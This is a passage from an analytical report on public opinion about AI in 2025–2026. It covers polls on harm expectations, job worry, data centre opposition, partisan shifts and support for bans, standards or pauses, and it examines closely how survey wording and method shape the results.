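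News outlets and commentators reacted to Coxon's resignation in different ways. Axios focused on the odds of catastrophe that AI researchers give one another. SiliconANGLE reported that hundreds of industry figures responded, some alarmed and others doubtful. One investor asked whether Anthropic would list the danger in its IPO documents. The Daily Wire treated the alarm as hysteria and stressed that Coxon wanted government regulation. Forlini complained that Coxon had left readers anxious without telling them what to do.

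Within two days, the reaction was itself in the news. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. Coxon had given up a job, a colleague had backed him, and the summer's incidents were still fresh. Any of these could explain the spread, and the amplification framework is compatible with all of them. Critics call the framework untestable because it could have explained the outcome just as easily if the post had not spread.

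### Whether the public mood followed

If this much attention changed how Americans expected AI to affect their lives, their answers should have shifted when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked again whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives.

| Survey | More harm (%) | More good (%) | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44 | 38 | 18 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 34 | 11 |
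| September 2026 | 53 | 34 | 13 |

The rise came before the September warnings. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm grew by 11 points, well beyond sampling error, while the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good by four. Much of the change may have come from undecided people making up their minds, though these totals don't show how individuals moved.

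Talk of extinction doesn't seem to explain that rise. On March 24, the day after Quinnipiac finished its March interviews, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on from existential risk and was using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. That is one observer's impression, not a count of articles.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found in both April 2025 and March 2026 that 21% of people thought AI affected their day-to-day lives "a lot". Their expectations became darker over the same period, which fits the idea that they were responding to what they heard about AI, including news about jobs. But some may have had worse experiences without thinking that AI affected them more.

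In September, after the most widely viewed warning, the share expecting harm was 53%, two points lower than in March. If the September survey had the same 3.3-point margin of error as the March survey, the margin for the difference is about 4.7 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. A large jump in that share between those two dates is very unlikely.

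Expectations could have changed a lot in the six months between the two polls without the results showing it. They might have improved over the summer and worsened again in September, or jumped for a few days and settled before the interviews. The wording also matters, because someone can become much more afraid of extinction and still expect AI to help with the shopping. The September Quinnipiac University Poll also included a question about threats to human survival, but the March poll did not.

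Concern about AI ending humanity rose between YouGov's surveys of late 2024 and September 2026, but the surveys can't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to Coxon's post. If the post raised that fear and little else, its effect was as narrow as that of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines.

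## How jobs, data centers and party loyalty shape worry

People who feel uneasy about AI often express this as worry about something specific. Most Americans worry about jobs, and in 2026 they increasingly worried about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The party people support also predicts how worried they are, though in the opposite direction from a few years ago. In each case, people are either attaching a general unease to a specific issue or reacting to something that has changed.

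### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but fewer than half of workers fear for their own. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 71% of adults expected fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. Lippert reports that across 37 countries, more people also expect AI to cause job losses than job growth.

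Far fewer people say their own work is in danger. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. The table shows Pew's forecasts alongside this worry. The last column covers only people who were working, and its figure for those aged 65 and over is based on fewer than 100 workers.

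| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 (%) | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 (%) | Workers worried about their own job, early 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | 33 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | 48 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | 40 |
| 65+ | 58 | 63 | 30 |
| All | 64 | 71 | 41 |

People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but don't worry about their own are not necessarily mistaken. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the prediction of fewer jobs would be right, and most workers would still have been right not to worry. The two questions also measure different things, since predicting fewer jobs is a risk belief, while the question about one's own job asks about worry. A plumber two years from retirement could be sure that there will be fewer jobs without worrying about losing their own.

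Wishful thinking may widen the gap, because people tend to rate their own risks below other people's. But nobody can show that workers are too optimistic about AI until it is clear how many lose their jobs. And Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found that more people expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society.

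People also know their own work firsthand but learn about the national job market mostly from the news. YouGov found that 35% of workers feared losing their job or hours to AI in July 2023, and the figure was 34% or 35% in each of its next three surveys. Forecasts for the country have become gloomier since 2024, which would make sense if the news changed faster than most people's jobs did. YouGov's figures seem to end before 2026, though, so they may miss a recent rise.

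The gap is widest among adults under 30, who are about as likely as people in their thirties and forties to expect fewer jobs but much less likely to fear for their own. The question's wording probably explains some of this, since a student who thinks no one will hire her has no job to lose. In a poll described by The Washington Times (2026), 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm their job opportunities and wages, more than in any older generation.

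### Using AI and worrying about it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center data show no clear sign that experience of AI at work makes people less afraid for their jobs. In the full sample, heavy users were more likely than non-users to worry about their own job (31% versus 26%), but non-users were much more likely to be without a job. Among people who were working, about 42% of heavy users, 38% of light users and 46% of non-users were worried. Only about 110 working people were non-users, so sampling error could account for the differences.

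Heavy users of AI were less pessimistic about jobs in general, with 26% expecting a "very negative" effect on employment, compared with 41% of non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that heavy users also had a better opinion of AI's effect on the country, even after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Hearing a lot about AI made no difference once use was taken into account.

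None of this shows that using AI reduces worry, because people who expect good things from a tool are more likely to pick it up. People who use AI more are sometimes more worried about it. In an older YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, but are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

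Annenberg's figures also count any use of AI, at home or at work. An employee who chooses to use a chatbot for dull paperwork is in a different position from one whose manager has bought a system to do half her job. A better study would survey workers before and after their employer introduced AI, and compare them with similar workers whose employer had not.

### Data centers

Opposition to data centers rose steeply in 2026, while opinion of AI itself barely moved. Annenberg found that the share of adults opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be sampling error.

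Annenberg questioned mostly the same people both times, which makes the result more informative than two separate polls would be. With separate samples, part of any change may come from having reached different kinds of people. When the same people answer twice, their fixed characteristics cancel out, and the estimate of change becomes more precise. The variance of the change is

Var(change) = Var(first) + Var(second) − 2 Cov(first, second).

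The last term is zero for separate samples. It is positive, and so makes the variance smaller, when people who were more opposed than average in spring are still more opposed than average in summer. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Treating the two surveys as separate samples gives a similar rise of 11.8 points but a wider interval (6.9 to 16.6).

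The repeated interviews cannot show why people changed their minds. Being asked about data centers in March may have made some of them pay more attention to the subject, although that is unlikely to explain a rise this large. The published averages also don't show whether the people who turned against data centers kept the same opinion of AI.

Other polls also show that data centers are unpopular, but the level of opposition depends on the answers offered. According to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed in early March, a larger share than opposed a nuclear power plant. Annenberg's 49% comes from about the same time, but 30% of its sample said they neither supported nor opposed data centers, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll was either for or against.

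Opponents of data centers often talk about electricity and water. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that Sharmin Hossain, a protester at a rally in Philadelphia in August 2026, was worried about climate change, heavy water use and rising electricity costs. She also objected that data centers help technology companies expand surveillance. Public First's polling slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), show that more Americans came to see data centers as a drain on resources between January and July.

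Yet people also care what data centers are used for. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes an online poll of 2,007 adults by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more data centers. In the poll, 42% supported building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 24% opposed it. When the purpose was training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% were against. Objections to noise or the loss of farmland would apply to both kinds, although some people may have heard that AI training uses more power.

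Public First's head of research, Seb Wride, concludes that opposition to data centers "is reflecting growing concern about AI in general". Annenberg's results support only part of that. Dislike of AI may help explain why so many people oppose them, but expectations about AI did not get worse between March and July, so growing pessimism can't explain why opposition rose.

The rise could still come from people directing existing unease at something they had not thought about before. If a mood is a disposition to have emotions, the target can change while the amount of unease stays the same. A planned building is an easier target than a computer program because residents can see the site and attend the hearing. Alternatively, people may have learned more about what data centers do to electricity bills and water supplies.

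One comparison slightly favors learning as the explanation. If existing unease about AI had shifted to data centers, opposition to them should have grown most among the people gloomiest about AI. Non-users are much gloomier than heavy users, but opposition rose by 11 points among non-users and by 12 among heavy users. The test is rough because some people moved between the two groups from spring to summer. Annenberg could run a better one with its individual responses, by checking whether the people who expected the most harm from AI in spring were the most likely to turn against data centers by summer.

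People are more pessimistic about jobs in the country than about their own, but the pattern reverses for data centers. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that voters were less willing to accept data centers near their homes than in the nation as a whole. A habit of assuming that harm happens to other people therefore cannot fully explain the gap over jobs. Most workers have not lost a job to AI, but a new data center nearby would bring them noise and construction while most of its benefits went elsewhere.

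Public First says opposition to data centers is, for now, unique to the United States. Its polling earlier in 2026 found substantially less support for them there than in other countries.

### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but now Democrats are more worried. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes the first part of this change, using Pew's question about whether people are more concerned than excited. The 2026 figures come from a September 2026 Pew report, which Roser cites. Pew did the interviews in June, before that September's warnings about extinction. The table also includes figures on confidence from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The figures for each party include independents who lean toward it.

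| Pew measure | Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46 | 59 |
| | 2025 | 51 | 50 |
| | 2026 | 56 | 49 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54 | 70 |
| | 2026 | 74 | 61 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 |
| | 2026 | 65 | 53 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by ten points among Democrats and fallen by ten among Republicans. The national figure did not show this change, or that younger and older adults had also moved in opposite directions.

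YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. The parties are only seven points apart in Pew's survey, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The two gaps are not directly comparable, because YouGov ran its survey in September, after the warnings, and these figures count only people who answered "very serious".

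Party affiliation is a poor predictor of what any one person thinks about AI, since about half of Republicans are mainly concerned about it. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and its statistical model explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. This is consistent with Pew's 2025 figures, in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned.

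### Whether people are following their leaders

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many adopt the position of a politician they trust. Political scientists call the politician's stated position a party cue. For a cue to work, a leader has to take a recognizable position, and supporters have to hear about it and give the leader's judgment more weight than any view they already hold. A cue can also push people away, as when Democrats turn against something because a Republican president praises it. Cues should matter most on unfamiliar subjects, where people have few opinions of their own.

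President Trump's administration has strongly promoted AI, so party cues could explain why Republicans have become less concerned about it and Democrats more concerned. Party cues explain opinion on data centers less well. Republican opposition to them rose from 39% to 54% in Annenberg's surveys, even though the administration had made building them a priority by the spring of 2026. Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%.

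The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* describes a Politico poll in which opposition grew faster among Democrats, but in that poll too, support fell across the public. Party cues may have kept Republicans from becoming as opposed as Democrats, but Republicans still moved in the same direction. TechRadar (2026) reports that Trump later accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty. That cue was much blunter, but it probably came too late to affect Annenberg's summer interviews.

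Many people also don't see a clear party line on AI. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any area. But 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better. That split looks more like loyalty to a candidate than knowledge of either one's plans for AI.

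A different explanation is that people worry more about AI when they distrust the government in charge of it. This fits the timing well. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2023, under a Democratic president, and less concerned in 2026, under a Republican one. Confidence in the government to regulate AI reversed as well. The share with low confidence rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans.

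Democrats still seem to have faith in regulation itself. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States to do so. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

Distrust of the government does not easily explain some other results. Democratic concern rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, although concern rose in every age group in that period and ChatGPT is a likelier cause. If distrust explained the worry, conservatives should also have become less afraid of extinction after Trump took office, but YouGov's two readings show no drop. Their fear may have dropped and then returned because of the warnings of September 2026, but two readings can't show that.

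Feelings about AI companies may have contributed too. Since 2024, Republicans have become more confident in these companies and Democrats less confident. The Washington Times reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. But Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

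Age explains little of the 20-point swing between the parties. Democrats are younger on average, and concern among adults under 30 has risen by 13 points since 2023. But even if a quarter of Democrats and a tenth of Republicans were under 30, that rise would account for only about two points of the swing.

The subjects people now connect with AI probably matter more. In Annenberg's surveys, the gap between Democrats and Republicans expecting harm was 21 points for the environment and 16 for jobs, but 9 for privacy and 4 for medical research. If people were only following a party line for or against AI, the gaps should be more even. Now that people associate AI with power stations and layoffs as well as chatbots, Democrats may have started to judge it by concerns they already had. Park reports a rise in expected environmental harm, which fits this account.

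These explanations overlap, because party leaders can teach their supporters to distrust a government or a company. A change of party in the White House would help to separate them. If Democrats relaxed and Republicans became more worried before the new president said much about AI, distrust of the government in office would be the better explanation. If worry shifted only after the new president took a clear position, cues from party leaders would be the better explanation. If Democrats stayed worried under a president of their own party, their worry would more likely come from what they think AI does to jobs and the environment.

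## Which policies people support when they have to choose

When Americans have to choose, most prefer mandatory safety standards for advanced AI to either a ban or no regulation. When polled on one proposal at a time, majorities also support a ban or a pause, but most of that support disappears when people can pick a milder measure. Worried people seem to want some kind of protection, and which kind they pick depends heavily on the options offered.

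### From worry to protection

Political psychologists have found that anxious people tend to favor policies that promise to protect them. For *Anxious Politics* (2015), Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian ran experiments that made some participants anxious about threats such as disease and terrorism. These participants looked for more information about the threat, put more trust in people who seemed able to deal with it, and gave more support to protective policies.

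People can disagree about what would protect them, though. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Leonie Huddy, Stanley Feldman and colleagues surveyed Americans about terrorism. People who thought another attack was likely supported military action more, but people who felt anxious supported it less. Similarly, someone who fears losing control of AI may want to slow it down, while someone who fears a Chinese lead may feel safer if American companies speed up. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that put this choice to registered voters. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

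The best evidence linking fears about AI to policy preferences concerns belief in risk rather than anxiety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support both for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of advanced AI. Among people with similar demographics, politics and levels of trust, those one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing development and 0.59 higher in support for bans.

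These figures probably overstate how much risk beliefs shape policy preferences. Perceived risk correlated at 0.64 with support for bans, exactly as support for slowing down did. Support for a closely related policy would normally be expected to be the stronger predictor, which suggests that all the questions partly measured a general attitude to AI.

A habit of agreeing with everything explains little of this support. The survey asked people whether they supported regulation that slows AI down and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition. Perfectly consistent answers would have made the second average 3.10, so the habit added only a few tenths of a point.

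The link looked much weaker in the Pew data that Rafe and colleagues analyzed, where the questions about worry and regulation had different answer formats. Its true strength is probably between the two results.

Preferences also depend on what people think of the rules already planned. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with a probability sample of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate. Two equally worried people can therefore want different policies because one of them thinks the authorities are already dealing with the problem adequately.

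Still, most of the evidence suggests that people favor restricting AI. Rutgers University found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In March 2026, CBS News reported that more people in its poll wanted government policy to restrict AI than to promote it. Those who expected AI to reduce jobs were particularly likely to want restrictions.

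### Whether people make up their answers

Some political scientists doubt that answers like these reflect opinions people held before the interview. Philip Converse made the classic case for this doubt in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which compared the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones, but they predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and that most of the others answered as if flipping a coin.

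Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability, even among people with real opinions. But people do sometimes give opinions about things they cannot know anything about. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", about a third took a position on it.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller offered a less bleak explanation. He argued that most people have many half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue, picked up largely from politicians and the news. When a pollster calls, they make up an answer on the spot from whichever of these thoughts come to mind first. A woman who has read about both AI-designed drugs and runaway AI might favor a pause after a question about safety and oppose it after a question about medicine.

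If some answers to polls about AI are random, as in Converse's account, they would spread evenly across the options and make majorities look smaller than they are. In Zaller's account, people answer from whatever comes to mind, so a question that reminds everyone of the same thing can tilt their answers the same way, and even a huge majority may depend on the wording.

Two polls about the speed of AI development, both from randomly recruited panels, suggest that people without an opinion are not inflating the share of alarmed answers. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option. In September, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported answers that add up to 99% without one.

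| View of AI's pace | Pew, February 2026 (%) | AP-NORC, September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63 | 64 |
| About right | 19 | 27 |
| Too slow | 2 | 8 |
| Not sure | 16 | – |

The share saying "too fast" was only one point higher in AP-NORC's poll than in the earlier poll, even though the extinction warnings came between the two. The other two answers together gained 14 points. If unsure people tended to go along with the general alarm when they had to answer, the "too fast" share should have been clearly higher.

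Opinions about which party should handle AI look less settled. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". If Zaller is right, policy preferences could change a lot once the parties take clearer positions.

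Some pollsters try to avoid made-up answers by giving people information first. In August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's benefits and then about concerns such as bad actors using it to take down energy grids. But this information also determines which thoughts come to mind. The results show what the public might think after reading a briefing that most voters will never see.

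### A ban, standards or no rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on how people choose between policies. The institute favors regulating advanced AI and publishes its polls for policymakers, so it has an interest in finding support for regulation. Its *New Polling* (April 2026) said that voters in closely contested districts and states "want AI guardrails".

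For the June survey, the institute questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Most questions were forced choices, though people could say they were not sure. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make biological weapons or AI evading human control. The temporary ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Without regulation, users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

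| Choice | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| No local data center, or one with no AI rules | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| No local data center, or one with AI guardrails | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| A local data center with AI guardrails, or one with no AI rules | 73 | 6 | 21 |

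The ban won easily against no regulation, with 63% of voters choosing it, but lost badly to mandatory standards. At most 21% of voters can have chosen the ban both times, so at least two thirds of those who chose it over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

If a pollster asks only whether people support a ban, each person has to imagine the alternative. Someone who assumes that companies would otherwise do as they like will probably say yes, while someone who assumes that the government would otherwise set strict standards may say no. The pollster would then count one as a supporter and the other as an opponent, even if they agreed completely about which policies are best.

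Single-proposal questions can also leave unclear what a policy would do. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) shows that 76% of adults thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. This requirement would be a safety standard if companies can supply the proof, but a ban on releasing advanced systems if nobody knows how to prove them safe. Campaigners often collect figures like these without including alternative policies. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a poll in which 77% of voters said the government should do more to regulate AI, which could range from requiring warning labels to imposing a ban.

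Asking about one proposal at a time can give much the same result as asking people to choose. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 65% of voters supported a formal review before release when the question gave no alternative, and 68% chose a similar review over a lighter approach. Offering an alternative matters most for drastic measures, which many people accept only when the other option is worse.

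Forced choices can mislead too. The institute says 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data center with guardrails. Those figures must come from the question in which both options included a data center, because only 47% of all voters chose a data center when they could refuse one. The figures would therefore include anyone who wanted no data center but picked the regulated one as the lesser evil, which is not the same as accepting it.

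The wording also helped mandatory standards. Their description included the disasters that the safeguards were supposed to prevent, so people could choose them without judging whether the safeguards would work. The same problem affects the institute's most popular proposal, a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which 86% wanted although the question did not explain how it would work. Standards were also the moderate option between two extremes, which many people find attractive in itself. But that can't explain why voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, since neither is a compromise.

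Random answers can't explain the largest majorities. If people without an opinion had chosen at random between mandatory standards and no regulation, half of them would have chosen no regulation. Only 8% of voters did, so at most 16% can have answered at random. Zaller's explanation is harder to rule out, because a question that mentions biological weapons gives everyone the same reason to want standards.

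The opt-in sample is a bigger problem for the results by age than for the totals. Overall, 56% of the voters the institute surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 52% of adults that Pew found in the same month. But the institute's figure was 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. Pew found a gap of four points between adults under 30 and those 65 and over. The surveys differ in wording, age groups and whom they cover, but probably not by enough to explain such a large difference. The young people in the institute's panels may be unusually comfortable with AI, so the share of young voters who prefer required review to voluntary review may be higher than the half it found.

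In 2023, the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This is only mildly reassuring, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel.

### What the data center questions add

The data center questions help explain why people oppose these buildings. The share who preferred no data center fell from 57% to 38% when the proposed center came with AI guardrails. These guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs, but not noise, water or electricity bills.

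The 19-point drop suggests that part of the opposition is about AI, as Public First argued, because rules for the AI inside the building should have made no difference to people who objected only to the building. But "guardrails" may also just sound reassuring, and some voters may have assumed they would protect the neighborhood. The 38% who still refused may have had local objections or doubted that the rules would work.

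Reported support for state AI laws also depends on how answers are combined. The institute asked who should regulate AI. Half of voters wanted to let states do so until Congress passes a federal law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI at all. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could add the first and last groups and report that 66% would let federal rules eventually replace state ones. Both totals are correct, and both include the half of voters who would let states regulate AI until Congress acts.

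### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, but more prefer slowing down. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what companies in the United States should do. Forty-seven percent said companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

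Quinnipiac also asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. This question is better than most that ask about a single proposal, because it mentions a drawback. But many people think AI is moving too fast and would see a slowdown as a benefit. A harder test would mention something they would not want, such as a delay in new medicines. At least 9% of adults supported the standards but did not want companies to slow down or stop, so they probably saw the slowdown as a drawback they would accept.

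The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey let people support every option. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 adults reached by text message and through an online panel. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until companies prove it safe, so at least a third must have supported both. A person can consistently want a pause first and slow development later, but the two policies would have very different immediate effects, and the totals don't show which one these people would choose if they had to.

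Among people who said they worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. This group was small and perhaps unreliable, but its answers show how easily people can endorse incompatible policies one after the other.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged caution. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, people read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The survey also mentioned "enormous benefits", but the warning about speed probably made a pause seem more urgent.

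Support for stopping AI development depends mostly on what else people can choose:

| Survey | What people could support | Alternative offered | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | None | Just under 67 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21 |
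| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, and two others | 30 |

The surveys differ in wording, date and sample, so the exact figures are not comparable, but the pattern is clear enough. About six in ten Americans would accept a halt if the alternative were leaving AI companies alone, and between two and three in ten prefer a halt to a milder restriction. Campaigners for a pause can truthfully cite the larger number, but it does not mean that most people prefer a pause to standards.

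Rating goals one by one has the same weakness as rating policies one by one. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same about promoting innovation. At least three in ten must have given both answers. Their answers don't show whether they would support a rule that improved control but delayed a useful product.

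### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare.

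Every proposal combined three features: its aim (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and where the rules would apply (nationally or internationally). People picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. A computer combined the features at random, so proposals aimed at safety were otherwise the same, on average, as those aimed at innovation. If people chose one kind of proposal more often, the aim must have been the reason.

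People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 points. The gaps between governments and firms, and between international and national rules, were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates how often safety won when people had to choose between the two aims. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so each aim could only win half the time. If *p* is the percentage of the remaining pairs in which people chose safety, then

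0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *p* = 56,

which makes *p* about 61. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about six times in ten.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
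| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg say that people in all seven countries prioritize safety, but the result for China, though in the same direction, was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The samples came from online panels, which in several countries included too few people with little education. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the results rather than produced them.

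People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a stronger preference for safety, as did people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable. Left-right ideology made no difference to people's choices, unlike in the German data from 2023. These results support a link between risk beliefs and policy preferences in several countries. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the proposals, not the beliefs about risk, so the experiment can't show that seeing AI as risky causes people to prefer safety. A general dislike of AI could explain both the belief and the preference.

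### Whether these preferences are more than a mood

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people do not have "diffuse or fragmented attitudes" about governing AI, and that their opinions follow identifiable principles. The experiment shows that the answers are not all random, but it is much weaker evidence that individuals have organized views.

The same average can come from a few people with firm views or many people with weak ones. Safety would win about 61% of the time if everyone leaned slightly toward it, but also if 21% of people always chose it and the rest chose at random. Converse thought something close to the second pattern was happening in the 1950s. Each person made nine choices, so Lundgren and Tallberg could check how many people chose safety consistently.

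They also treat the similar results for work, policing and warfare as a sign of structure, but someone with a vague unease about AI would choose "safety" whatever the subject, without having thought about any of them. The preferences that changed with the subject are better evidence. People favored governments over firms for policing and warfare but not for the workplace, and their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. Vague unease alone would not produce these differences, which make sense because businesses run workplaces and wars cross borders.

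But people preferred governments to firms by three to four points more in the second and third sets of questions than in the first. The average preference was only about three points, so people probably had almost no preference at the start. Many seem to have formed one during the survey, much as Zaller would predict. The preference for safety did not change significantly from one set to the next, which suggests that people already held it before the survey.

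People also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. The random design keeps this from distorting the averages, but it suggests that some people did not have firm opinions about the proposals.

The preference for safety over innovation is therefore probably real, and it exists in most of the countries studied. It is also very general, since people who choose to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" may want anything from a warning label on chatbots to a ban on AI that is smarter than humans.

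## What it takes to believe in a particular safety strategy

To believe in a particular safety strategy, a person needs a view on six things: which risk it would reduce, who would carry it out, what they would do, how that would lower the risk, what drawbacks it would have, and what would happen without it. Few people could form a view on all six, but they can still hold a sensible opinion. Most airline passengers, for example, support aircraft inspections without knowing what the inspectors look for. They rely on somebody else to know, so their support depends on whom they trust.

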